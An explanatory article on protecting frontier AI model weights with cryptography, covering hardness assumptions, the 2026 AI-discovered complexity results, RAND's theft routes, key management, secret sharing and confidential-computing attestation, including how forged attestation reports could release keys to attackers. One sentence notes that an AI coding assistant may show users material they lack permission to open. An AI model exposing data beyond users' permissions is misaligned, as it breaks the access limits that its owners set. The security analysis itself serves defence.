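# Can cryptography keep AI model weights secret over time?

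## What does it mean to protect a model with a hard mathematical problem?

A stored AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a much smaller amount of code. Training sets the weights, and the code determines how the model uses them to turn an input into an answer. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private. They protect the files with encryption, which scrambles data so that it looks like noise to anyone without the key. Much of modern encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, so cryptographers call the belief that they are a hardness assumption. An encrypted model stays secret only while the assumptions behind its encryption hold.

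That belief came under official scrutiny on 2 December 2026, when three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports their statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". But on the same day the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that two days later the government had still not said which algorithms the discoveries affect.

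### Why theft is permanent

Nearly everything a developer spends on a model goes into producing its weights. A report on securing model weights by RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs, and to use the weights without restriction or monitoring needs the model's architecture and hardware to run it. The structure of the weights may reveal the architecture, and RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

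An intruder can also copy the weights without altering the file, so the owner may never learn of the theft, as SecurityWeek noted. A developer who does learn of it has no fix comparable to changing a stolen password, because retraining produces a new model and does not affect the stolen copy. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak, and possibly a second, of a model that ranked among the best then available. The count is based on press reports about a language model from Meta and one from the French company Mistral.

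Encryption protects weights more fully than it protects the ideas in proprietary code. A developer can encrypt a source-code repository exactly as it encrypts weights, but the valuable part of the code is often an idea, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* observes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can convey some such ideas.

### A 2 TB file and a 32-byte key

A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 × 10^12 bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB). To encrypt the file, the developer's software generates a random 256-bit number, the data key, and uses it with AES-256, the standard symmetric cipher, meaning that the same key encrypts and decrypts. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so the file makes 125 billion blocks. In the most common mode, AES-GCM, a single message can hold only about 69 gigabytes, so the software has to cut the file into at least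 30 pieces.

The data key is now as sensitive as the weights, and the software encrypts it in turn, this time with public-key encryption. Here there are two keys: a public one, with which anybody can encrypt, and a private one, which alone decrypts. Engineers call the whole arrangement envelope encryption. It exists because public-key operations are slow and suit short inputs, and because a developer who wants to change who may open the file can then re-encrypt 32 bytes and leave the 2 TB alone. (Who should hold the private key, and in what hardware, is the business of key management.)

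An attacker who has obtained both the encrypted file and the encrypted data key can either break AES to decrypt the file directly or break the public-key scheme to recover the data key and decrypt the file with it. RAND counted the size of frontier models as a help to defenders because large transfers are easier to notice. Transferring 2 TB takes about 27 minutes over a fully used 10-gigabit link. But once an attacker has recorded the encrypted file, the model's size no longer helps defenders, because the attacker then needs only the data key, which is at most 32 bytes long.

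### Confidentiality as a game

To prove that an attacker cannot read a file, cryptographers need a precise definition of what that means. The one they use goes back to Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali in the early 1980s and takes the form of a game between an attacker and a referee.

1. The referee generates a key pair and publishes the public key.
2. The attacker chooses any two messages of equal length. Let one be the real weights and the other 2 TB of zeros.
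3. The referee tosses a fair coin, encrypts the message that the coin selects, and hands over the result.
4. The attacker guesses which message it was.

Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so the score that matters is the attacker's advantage:

advantage = | 2 × Pr[the guess is right] − 1 |

An attacker's advantage is 0 if they guess blindly and 1 if they are always right. An encryption scheme is secure if no attacker with a feasible amount of computing power has an advantage noticeably above 0.

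A real thief does not already have the weights but may know a good deal about them, for instance that the secret model is a lightly modified version of a public one. Letting the attacker choose the messages covers that case. The game also covers partial leaks. If an attacker could work out from the encrypted file only whether the first weight is positive, they could choose two messages that differ in that respect and win every time.

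Under this definition, public-key encryption must use fresh randomness. Otherwise, the attacker could encrypt both candidates with the public key and compare the results with the encrypted message they were given. The definition doesn't require encryption to hide a message's length, because the two candidates must be equally long. Anyone who sees a 2 TB encrypted file can therefore guess that the model has about a trillion parameters, unless the developer pads the file. A stricter version of the game also lets the attacker request the decryption of any other ciphertext (encrypted message), which matters for servers that respond to messages from strangers.

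The referee keeps the private key throughout the game, and the attacker sees only ciphertext. The game doesn't cover stolen keys, bribed staff, or computers that leak information through their timing or power use. An attacker could use any of these to steal the weights, even if the scheme is secure in the game.

### Security levels and reductions

Cryptographers measure a scheme by its security level, the base-2 logarithm of the work that the best known attack needs. At 128 bits, an attack takes about 2^128, or 3.4 × 10^38, operations. A machine that performed a billion billion operations a second would need about eleven trillion years. Each additional bit doubles the work, so a mathematical advance that makes an attack a million times faster lowers the security level by about 20 bits. At 108 bits, the same machine would need about ten million years. RSA with a 3,072-bit key and the elliptic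 curve P-256 are both conventionally rated at about 128 bits. Because these ratings are based on the best *known* attack, the discovery of a better one could lower them suddenly.

A reduction is a proof that anyone who could win the game could also solve the mathematical problem with a little extra work. So if the problem is hard, nobody can win. The amount of extra work matters, because a reduction that multiplies the attacker's effort by 2^20 guarantees only 108 bits of security from a 128-bit problem.

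For the envelope around the 2 TB file, the proof goes by substitution. Start from the real situation, with the weights under the data key and the data key under the public key. Now replace the encrypted data key with an encryption of some unrelated random string. An attacker who reacts to the change has told two public-key ciphertexts apart, and has thus won the game against the public-key scheme. After the replacement, no trace of the data key remains outside the encrypted file, so swap the weights for zeros; an attacker who notices this has broken AES. Finally, put the genuine encrypted data key back, which gives the attacker one more chance against the public-key scheme. Adding up the steps gives

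advantage against the envelope ≤ 2 × (advantage against the public-key scheme) + (advantage against AES-256).

The terms are added together, so a very small value in one does not make up for a large value in another. If a developer uses AES-256 with a public-key scheme that somebody has broken, the encryption gives no protection against that person.

### Secrecy without assumptions

All of this is computational secrecy, meaning that the ciphertext contains the answer but extracting it takes too long. The one-time pad doesn't depend on that assumption. The sender combines each bit of the file with a fresh random key bit, so every possible 2 TB file is equally consistent with the ciphertext, and unlimited computing power does not help. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that this information-theoretic secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message. In the example, the developer would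 need 2 TB of random key, never reused, and would still have to store and move that much data in secret.

AES-256 needs only a 32-byte key to encrypt the whole file, but an attacker with unlimited computing power could try all 2^256 keys and recognise the one that yields sensible weights. Public-key encryption can never be information-theoretically secure. The public key determines what a working private key must do, so a long enough search always finds one.

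### What rests on what

The table sets out the assumptions that a developer might rely on for the two layers.

| Scheme | What an attacker must do | Grounds for believing it hard | Main quantum threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Factor N, the product of two large secret primes | Long failure to find a fast method; no proof that breaking RSA is as hard as factoring | Shor's algorithm |
| Elliptic curves (P-256, X25519, P-384) | Given points P and Q = kP on a curve, find k (the discrete logarithm) | Decades of failed attempts on well-chosen curves | Shor's algorithm |
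| Plain LWE schemes (e.g. FrodoKEM) | Given A and b = As + e modulo q, with small random errors e, find s | Failed attempts, and a proof linking random instances to the hardest ones | No efficient attack known |
| ML-KEM | The same, where A has extra algebraic structure | As for plain LWE, but the structure may help attackers | No practical attack known |
| AES-256 | Find the 256-bit key, or tell the output from random noise | Survival of public attack since the late 1990s; no reduction | Grover's algorithm |

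LWE stands for learning with errors. School algebra would recover s from the equations if they had no errors, but the usual elimination method magnifies the errors until they hide the solution. ML-KEM, the US standard for post-quantum key exchange, uses a structured form of the problem to keep keys small. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such findings, says that plain LWE schemes are less efficient but may give attackers fewer openings.

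A large enough quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could factor numbers and find discrete logarithms in polynomial time, which would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Grover's algorithm searches N possibilities in about √N quantum steps, so it would reduce the search for an AES-256 key from about 2^256 steps to about 2^128.

Unlike the other entries in the table, AES has no reduction tying its security to factoring or to any other problem that mathematicians had studied for its own sake. Its designers built it to resist the attacks they knew of, and others have spent a quarter of a century trying new ones. A proof by reduction offers less of an advantage over this record than it seems to, because it relies on another problem being hard, and the evidence for that is again that many people have tried and failed to solve it.

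### Why they remain assumptions

No public-key scheme has an unconditional security proof, and such a proof would have to settle a well-known open question called P versus NP. The question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of a Sudoku, which takes a long time to fill in but seconds to check. A private key is also easy to check, by encrypting something with the public key and seeing whether the private key recovers it. If P equalled NP, there would be a method for finding such keys that theorists would call fast, but it could still be far too slow to use. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards institute NIST, told Basu and Sabin that almost all cryptography would then be "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily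 broken in practice".

So anyone who proved a public-key scheme secure would also have proved that P ≠ NP, and as of early December 2026 nobody had published such a proof. But P ≠ NP would not imply that any public-key scheme is secure. It would mean only that some problems have no algorithm that is fast on *every* instance, whereas encryption needs a problem that is hard on almost all the instances that a key generator produces at random. A problem whose hard instances are rare could be enough to establish P ≠ NP and still be useless for making keys. In factoring, for example, half of all whole numbers are even, so a random large number usually has at least one factor that is easy to find, and RSA has to pick numbers of a special form to avoid this. Factoring is also probably not among the hardest problems in NP, so it might turn out to be easy even if P ≠ NP.

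LWE comes closest to closing the gap between random instances and the hardest ones. Oded Regev showed in 2005 that a method for solving random LWE instances would give a quantum algorithm for certain problems on every lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions), including the worst ones. This is an advantage over RSA. Still, these lattice problems ask only for approximate answers, and theorists do not expect them to be NP-hard at the degree of approximation that encryption needs, so their hardness has to be assumed separately.

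### The complexity results of 2026

AI systems settled several central questions of complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, and some of the answers may prove or disprove hardness assumptions that cryptography relies on.

The most directly relevant result counts against a hardness assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps, and the hypothesis was that for any algorithm the exponent must grow in proportion to n. On 26 October OpenAI announced a refutation, and a day later Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another, with a computer-checked proof. The search for an AES key can be written as a satisfiability problem, but the formula is far too small for OpenAI's algorithm to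 save any work. Using OpenAI's own parameters, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a size no computer could store.

The refutation has nonetheless affected cryptography in theory. CIRG mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that build on OpenAI's result and take slightly less than exponential time on ordinary computers. These attacks are separate from the quantum attack on structured lattices that Anthropic published in November.

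Other results seem more relevant to cryptography than they are. In late November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The theorem gives a lower bound on the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity defined for any square table of numbers. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's bound for an n × n table grows like exp(log^(4/3) n), which is faster than any polynomial but much slower than an exponential. Ignoring the unknown constant, the bound is roughly 2^19 for n = 1,000. Even if someone proved a bound of that size for a cipher, it would be far too small for a developer who wants 2^128, and it would hold only for the worst case.

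*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 20 November 2026) describes a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers. This proof changes even less for RSA, because attackers could always run an algorithm that works only if the hypothesis is true and check any factors it found by multiplying them. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists the Unique Games Conjecture among OpenAI's October proofs. That result shows that for many problems even a slightly better approximation is NP-hard, which is again worst-case hardness and depends on P ≠ NP.

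The theorems don't change the table above, but they do affect how much weight its third column deserves. The usual evidence for a hardness assumption is that capable people have tried for decades to refute it, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis had that kind of evidence. When that hypothesis was refuted, the complexity theorist Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, then raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP was proved. He is less optimistic about deployed encryption. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long and also expects some of the new algorithms to break cryptosystems now in use. Both could happen, for the reasons given above. However, Basu and Sabin noted on 28 November that no AI had publicly broken a widely used modern encryption algorithm, and the agencies' statement four days later named no such algorithm that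 had been broken.

### Who the attackers are

RAND sorts attacks on model weights into five categories of operational capacity (OC), each of which includes the abilities of those below it:

- **OC1:** amateurs.
- **OC2:** professional criminals looking for easy opportunities.
- **OC3:** cybercrime syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- **OC4:** routine operations by leading state-level cyber organisations.
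- **OC5:** top-priority operations by the most capable states.

Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, describe the defences needed against each category of attacker. With the help of 32 experts, RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights and estimated which attackers could use them. Eight were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 attackers but feasible for states.

Encryption deals with only part of that list. Someone who taps a cable or steals a disk gets ciphertext and must break the encryption to read the weights. An attacker can avoid having to do this by bribing an engineer with access, or by exploiting an unknown flaw in a server where the weights are already decrypted. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and the hardness of the mathematical problem gives no protection against an insider who is allowed to use the key.

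Where the mathematics does apply, its protection varies less between attacker categories than that of most defences. An attack that takes 2^128 operations is beyond both an amateur and a superpower. This lasts until somebody finds a better attack, and RAND gives examples of states that developed novel kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them. The published security level is therefore an upper limit on the protection a defender can count on against OC5 attackers.

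### Stored, in transfer, in use

Security engineers distinguish three states of data, which RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* calls at rest, in transit and in use. The 2 TB file passes through all three, and the envelope protects it better in some than in others.

Encryption protects stored weights almost completely if the keys are kept elsewhere. The disk holds ciphertext, so a thief who takes it would have to break AES-256 or the public-key layer to read the weights.

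When a developer transfers model weights, for example from a training cluster to a data centre that serves customers, the two machines usually use public-key cryptography to agree on a fresh key, then encrypt the traffic with it. An eavesdropper can record everything, including the messages that set up the key. If someone breaks the public-key scheme ten years later, the eavesdropper can decrypt the recording, and nothing the developer does in the meantime can prevent it. Cryptographers call this strategy "harvest now, decrypt later", and the NSA said in December that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose.

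Ordinary encryption doesn't protect a model's weights while the model is running. A processor needs the actual weight to multiply it by an input, so the weights have to be decrypted inside a machine, and for a popular model this happens in many machines at once, around the clock. Hardware can reduce the exposure by keeping the weights encrypted in memory and decrypting them only inside the chip, but their secrecy then depends on the chip as well as on the mathematics.

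## Who holds the keys to encrypted weights, and how are the keys protected?

Encrypting the 2 TB file leaves the developer with two small secrets to guard, the data key and the private key that decrypts it. Some machine must be able to use both keys to run the model. An attacker who can get that machine to use the keys for them doesn't need to break any encryption.

### From generation to destruction

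A private key is usually kept in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant computer that generates keys and uses them internally. Its interface has no command for exporting a private key in readable form. The module first generates the key pair and the data key, and this step is secure only if nobody can predict the module's random numbers. If a faulty generator can produce only 2^32 different keys, an attacker who tests a billion keys a second finds the right one in under five seconds, even if each key is 256 bits long. RAND cites the real case of TETRA, a radio standard that police forces use, whose export version had a backdoor that cut its keys to 32 bits. The backdoor dated from 1995 and became public only in 2023.

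Next, the system wraps the data key, which means encrypting it with a public key. The security of this step relies on the hardness assumption behind the public-key scheme. But if an intruder has replaced the public key in the configuration with their own, the system will encrypt the data key so that the intruder can decrypt it. A bug that writes the unwrapped data key to a log file is just as bad.

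A key-management service is software that sits in front of the HSMs, stores wrapped keys, records each use and enforces rules about who may use which keys. RAND recommends one from SL2 upwards, and at SL3 it also recommends keeping keys on machines that run nothing less secure. Storage is safe if the HSMs hold the only copies of the private key and nobody can override the rules. Experts told RAND that some organisations give people in operations or legal departments "break glass" access to all the relevant keys, for emergencies or legal compliance. A court that can compel the company to use that access can have the weights decrypted without breaking the encryption.

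When a server needs the model, it sends the wrapped data key to the service to be unwrapped. The service checks the request against an access policy, which might allow only inference servers in one data centre to unwrap this key, and might also require attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the code it is running. If the request passes, the module decrypts the data key and the service sends it to the server. This protection depends on credentials being used only by their rightful owners. A thief with a stolen credential doesn't need to steal the private key, because the module will decrypt the data key for them. Similarly, an attacker who broke into a reseller's account in 2011 could issue false certificates through Comodo, a company that vouches for the identity of websites.

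While the server decrypts the file, the data key sits in its memory, and the developer has to assume that no other program can read it there. A single software flaw can make that assumption false. RAND mentions LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability disclosed in January 2024 that let one program extract another's data from a graphics processor's memory. The key is in some ways more exposed than the weights, because it is short enough to leak through a side channel, such as a chip's power use or radio emissions. Many experts think it infeasible to leak terabytes this way because these channels carry so little data.

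Rotation means replacing keys on a schedule. The cheap form generates a new key pair and wraps the same data key again, which does nothing about a data key that has already leaked. The thorough form generates a new data key and re-encrypts all 2 TB. Neither protects a copy that a thief took earlier. Call the weights W, the old data key K₁ and the new one K₂:

- Before rotation, the thief copies Enc(K₁, W), together with K₁ wrapped under the old public key.
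- The developer replaces the file with Enc(K₂, W) and deletes the old version.
- Years later the thief obtains K₁, from a forgotten backup or by breaking the old public-key scheme, and decrypts the stolen copy.

A thief who has both the old key, K₁, and a copy of the file encrypted with it can still recover the model's weights, W, after the developer rotates to a new key, because the developer can't re-encrypt the thief's copy. RAND notes that the accidental exposure of a decryption key made the film industry's DVD copy protection permanently useless. Rotation does help against a thief who has K₁ but reaches the file only after the developer has re-encrypted it.

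The last step is to destroy the private key, which quickly disposes of a 2 TB file and all its encrypted backups because nobody can then unwrap the data key. This works only if no copy of either key survives and nobody ever breaks the public-key scheme. Destroying the private key by accident makes the encrypted weights just as unrecoverable. At SL5, RAND accepts that risk and rules out any recovery system for keys that protect weights. A developer who has spent $100 million on training may prefer to have a backup of the key, but an ordinary backup is another copy that someone could steal.

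### Splitting a key among several keepers

Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, is a way to back up a key so that no single person can recover it. In a 2-of-3 scheme, three people each hold one share, and any two of them can recover the key. Each share is a point on a straight line that encodes the key, and it takes two points to determine the line.

For a small example, do all arithmetic modulo 17, so that only the numbers 0 to 16 exist and 17 counts as 0 again. Let the secret be 5. The developer picks a random slope, say 9, which gives the line

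f(x) = 5 + 9x (mod 17).

The shares are f(1) = 14, f(2) = 23 − 17 = 6 and f(3) = 32 − 17 = 15, and the secret is f(0). Suppose the first and third keepers combine their shares. The line through them rises by 15 − 14 = 1 over two steps, so its slope is 1/2. Here 1/2 means the number that gives 1 when doubled, which is 9, because 2 × 9 = 18 and 18 − 17 = 1. Going back one step from x = 1 gives the secret, 14 − 9 = 5.

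A thief who has only the first share, 14, learns nothing about the secret. A secret of 0 would require a slope of 14, a secret of 1 would require a slope of 13, and so on, with one slope for each of the 17 possible secrets. The developer chose the slope at random from all 17 values, so every secret fits the share equally well, and even unlimited computing power would not help the thief. The developer must allow a slope of 0, because otherwise the thief could rule out 14 as the secret. A real 256-bit key needs a prime larger than 2^256, and a scheme that requires t keepers replaces the line with a random polynomial of degree t − 1.

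This is the same information-theoretic secrecy that the one-time pad provides, but it covers only the share. The encrypted file still depends on AES.

A patient thief could also collect enough shares over time by breaking into one keeper's safe this year and another's next year. Amir Herzberg and colleagues described a defence in 1995, proactive secret sharing, in which the keepers regularly change all the shares without changing the secret. Each keeper picks a random line through zero and sends every other keeper the line's value at that keeper's position. Suppose the three slopes are 6, 1 and 14. They add up to 21, which is 4 modulo 17, so the keepers add 4, 8 and 12 to their shares and get 1, 14 and 10. The new shares lie on the line 5 + 13x, and the secret is still 5. A thief who combines the old first share (14) with the new second share (14) gets a flat line and the wrong secret, 14.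 All 17 secrets are still equally likely, because the thief does not know how much the slope changed.

Refreshing fails if the thief gets two shares between one refresh and the next, or if the keepers don't delete their old shares and the messages they exchanged. If those messages travel over an ordinary encrypted network, an eavesdropper can also record them now, decrypt them later and work out how the old shares relate to the new ones. The scheme then depends on the hardness assumption behind the network's encryption, even though the shares themselves need none.

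AES normally needs the whole key, so two keepers have to combine their shares on some machine, and an attacker who controls that machine gets the key. Threshold decryption avoids this problem for the private key that decrypts the data key. Each keeper's HSM does part of the decryption with its own share, and the keepers combine only the partial results, so the private key never exists in one place. The output is still the complete data key, which the server needs unless several machines also run the model jointly on split weights. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights includes multiparty threshold cryptography among its defences against crime syndicates and insiders.

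### How many theft routes does encryption block?

RAND lists 38 theft routes but doesn't say how many encryption affects, so the table gives a rough count. It includes a route if strong encryption, with the keys stored elsewhere, could leave the thief with only ciphertext, or if the route is an attack on the encryption itself.

| RAND's category | Routes | Routes that encryption affects |
|---|---|---|
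| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 0 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 0 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 2 (flaws in encryption, deliberate backdoors) |
| Bypassing the security system | 3 | 2 (misconfigured storage, less secure extra copies) |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 0 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 1 (wiretaps) |
| Physical access | 7 | 5 (all except planted devices and penetrating secure hardware) |
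| Supply chain | 3 | 1 (vendors that hold data) |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **38** | **11 (29%)** |

The count is generous, because an armed group that takes over a running data centre finds servers with decrypted weights in memory as well as encrypted disks. Whether the cryptography is sound is the main issue in only three of the routes, or 8%: flaws in encryption, backdoors and wiretaps. These figures are shares of a list and don't measure how often thieves use each route. Still, RAND warns that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another, so a developer can't compensate for weak credentials with a better cipher.

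The three cryptographic routes may have become more important since RAND wrote about them in 2024. RAND expected that only a few capable states could break a foundational encryption scheme, and only at great expense, but noted that such a state could then use this capability cheaply, perhaps 10,000 times a year. If AI systems make the first break cheaper to find, more attackers will be able to take this route.

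### Fewer people and slower connections

Many of the other routes go through people or running machines, and RAND recommends reducing how many of them can reach readable weights. At SL3, at most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface with limited output, 50 may use an isolated network with direct access, and 20 may make copies. Each full copy needs approval from several people, including an executive such as the chief information security officer. Some of RAND's experts said that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to perhaps the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

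Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a two-party rule already in use at the company. An employee who needs the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically. This makes a single stolen credential less likely to expose the weights, but two employees could collude, or one could deceive the other.

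Anthropic excluded state attackers and "sophisticated insiders" from the scope of its standard. It defined sophisticated insiders as people who have access to systems that process the weights or can request it. The exclusion therefore covers the employees best placed to obtain a key.

Limiting outbound bandwidth slows theft because the weights file is large. RAND suggests that researchers could run any code they like on a server that returns no more than 400 KB an hour. Copying a 2 TB file at that rate would take about 570 years. A looser limit allows up to 50 researchers 1 GB each a month. If all 50 colluded, they would need 40 months to copy the whole file. However, a version with only 4 bits per weight often works reasonably well and would take up 500 GB, which they could copy in ten months. RAND adds that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities, and copying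 a quarter of the 4-bit version would take two and a half months. It therefore advises developers to set limits as if the file were at least ten times smaller than it is.

At SL4, the hardware limits the total data leaving the site to perhaps 5% of the size of the weights per year. For the 2 TB file, this is about 3.2 KB a second, or 800 tokens a second at roughly four bytes a token. All of the site's customers would share those tokens, which is very little for a popular model. Output limits were the subject of one of the most heated debates among RAND's experts. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. In May 2025, Anthropic called its own limits preliminary and expected to lower them until a thief would find it very hard to take the weights before someone noticed.

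Limiting how fast data can leave does not protect the key, because its 32 bytes would get out in about a third of a second even at 400 KB an hour. Keys need to be kept in a device that never outputs them. RAND would like to protect the weights in the same way, with a specialised hardware security module (HSM) that could run and fine-tune the model but not output its weights, though in 2024 it knew of no such device.

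### Why code is harder to lock away

Weights suit this kind of protection because few people ever need to read them. An engineer can serve or even fine-tune a model through an interface that never displays its weights. But programmers have to read code to edit it, so the access policy must release readable code to all of them every day, and copies end up on laptops and in documentation and collaboration tools. Disk encryption helps if someone steals a switched-off laptop, but not if malware is running on it while its owner works. RAND's rule that weights stay on servers from SL2 upwards would be very hard to apply to code, and RAND doubts in its 2026 report that a developer can isolate algorithmic insights completely.

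Code is also small. RAND's example of a large and complex insight is a training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code. At 40 bytes a line, 50,000 lines take up 2 MB, which would pass through the 400 KB-an-hour connection in five hours.

The 2026 report lists 44 ways to steal insights. Six are specific to insights, including approaching former employees and looking over someone's shoulder. Experts consulted for the report judged several routes feasible even for amateurs, including exposed credentials and misconfigured systems. An AI coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may also show users material they don't have permission to open.

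RAND's main answer is to divide the work into compartments. At its second insight level, this means informally sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. By the fourth level, compartments are separated cryptographically, so a spy who gets hired can leak the part they work on but can't read the rest. At the fifth level, nobody with access to a top compartment may work in another, which is a serious obstacle because researchers in this field often need to combine ideas from several areas.

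Some protections for code also protect the weights. Anthropic requires cryptographic signatures and, for some changes, extra reviews in the repositories that contain weights and security infrastructure. A signature shows who made a change. It doesn't hide the code, but it makes it harder to slip in a line that copies the data key elsewhere. RAND recommends that at least two people approve changes to sensitive code from SL3 upwards. For code that controls access to the weights, it adds a delay of at least 24 hours at SL4, so that an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight.

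## Can hardware keep weights secret while the model runs?

A server has to decrypt a model's weights to run it. On an ordinary server, the weights can then be read from memory by the operating system, by the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), and by anyone who administers either. Confidential computing prevents this by running the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor region that encrypts its memory and can prove to outsiders what code it runs. In data centres, the TEE is usually a whole virtual machine (VM), as with Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX protects individual programs.

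A TEE in the main processor (CPU) is not enough, because the graphics processor (GPU) holds the weights while it does most of a language model's arithmetic. According to Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the first GPU with a TEE, NVIDIA's H100, shipped in July 2023. Jang found no on-chip equivalent in the published documentation for Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic runs its models on all three kinds of chip, and when a developer copies weights to several kinds, an attacker can target the least protected one.

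### From boot to answer

Suppose the developer wants to run the 2 TB model in somebody else's data centre.

1. During manufacture, the vendor burns a secret into each processor, from which the processor derives a signing key. The vendor signs a certificate for the matching public key. Each GPU has its own key and certificate.
2. When the protected VM starts, the processor computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the software loaded into it. Engineers call this hash the measurement. Changing one byte of the software changes it completely.
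3. The VM generates a fresh key pair and asks the processor for an attestation report containing the measurement, the firmware version, a hash of the VM's new public key and a random number from the key server, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The GPU signs a second report about itself.
4. The developer's key server checks both signatures against the vendors' root certificates. It also checks that the measurement is on its approved list and that debug mode, which would let the host read the VM's memory, is off.
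5. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the 32-byte data key so that only the VM can decrypt it.
6. The VM decrypts the model file with the data key and encrypts the weights again, with AES-GCM, for the trip across the link to the GPU. The GPU decrypts them on arrival.
7. While the model runs, an encryption engine in the CPU scrambles everything that the VM writes to the memory modules outside the chip. The VM encrypts the finished answer and sends it to the user.

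Some of these steps depend mainly on mathematics and others mainly on the chip:

| Step | Mathematical assumption | What the hardware must do |
|---|---|---|
| Root key | Nobody can compute the private key from the public one | Resist probing and leaks |
| Measurement | Nobody can find another program with the same hash | Hash what it really loads and protect the result |
| Attestation and check | Nobody can forge a signature | Sign only true reports |
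| Release of the data key | Nobody can break the key exchange, even years later from a recording | Keep the VM's private key secret |
| Transfer to the GPU | AES is secure | Keep the link's session key secret |
| Computation | AES is secure (for the CPU's external memory) | Keep everyone else out of both chips and the GPU's memory |

Every row in the table depends on the hardware in some way, so better cryptography alone could not make a running model as safe as an encrypted file on a disk.

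Published accounts disagree about the last row. *C8s* (2026), which describes a confidential system for managing groups of servers, states that NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts the GPU's memory. Jang writes that the H100 only controls access to that memory. This matches NVIDIA's own description of the H100, in which the memory sits inside the same package as the GPU and NVIDIA relies on that package to keep probes out. The H100 therefore does not encrypt the weights in its memory while the model runs.

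To release the data key safely, the key server must also encrypt it for the machine whose report it checked. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the standard encryption for internet connections. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and in all seven a client could check a genuine machine but encrypt its data for a malicious one. A key server with this flaw could encrypt the data key for an attacker's machine even if every signature were genuine and every chip intact.

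### What a weak curve would mean

The main vendors sign attestation reports with ECDSA, a signature scheme based on elliptic curves, but they use different curves.

| Vendor and product | Signature on the report | Signatures on the vendor's certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX | ECDSA on P-256 | ECDSA on P-256 |
| AMD SEV-SNP | ECDSA on P-384 | RSA with 4,096-bit keys |
| NVIDIA H100 | ECDSA on P-384 | ECDSA on P-384 |
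| AWS Nitro Enclaves | ECDSA on P-384 | ECDSA on P-384 |

Suppose an attacker finds a fast way to compute discrete logarithms on 256-bit curves. They can then compute Intel's root private key from the public key in its published root certificate, and use it to certify a processor that doesn't exist. Next they sign a report that this processor is running the approved code, and include their own public key in it. All the signatures are valid, so the key server encrypts the data key for the attacker, who can now decrypt any copy of the file they have obtained. The attack requires no access to a chip, and the same root private key works against every key server that trusts Intel.

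The P-384 signature on the GPU's report might not help. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) obtained an Intel signing key by other means and used it to forge TDX reports. The forged reports let them present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and they passed NVIDIA's check while running a language-model service with no TEE.

AMD's arrangement depends on both 4,096-bit RSA and the P-384 elliptic curve being secure, and an attacker needs to break only one. Someone who could break the RSA key could certify their own P-384 key without breaking the curve.

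Forged signatures are a threat only while key servers accept them, so someone who breaks P-256 in 2035 can't use a forged report on a key server that stopped accepting P-256 in 2030. But the message that carries the data key is open to "harvest now, decrypt later", so a developer has to replace the key exchange before the signatures. Changing the signatures could take longer because the signing keys come from secrets in the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reported in October 2026 that Intel plans post-quantum cryptography for TDX. Intel expects to support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s.

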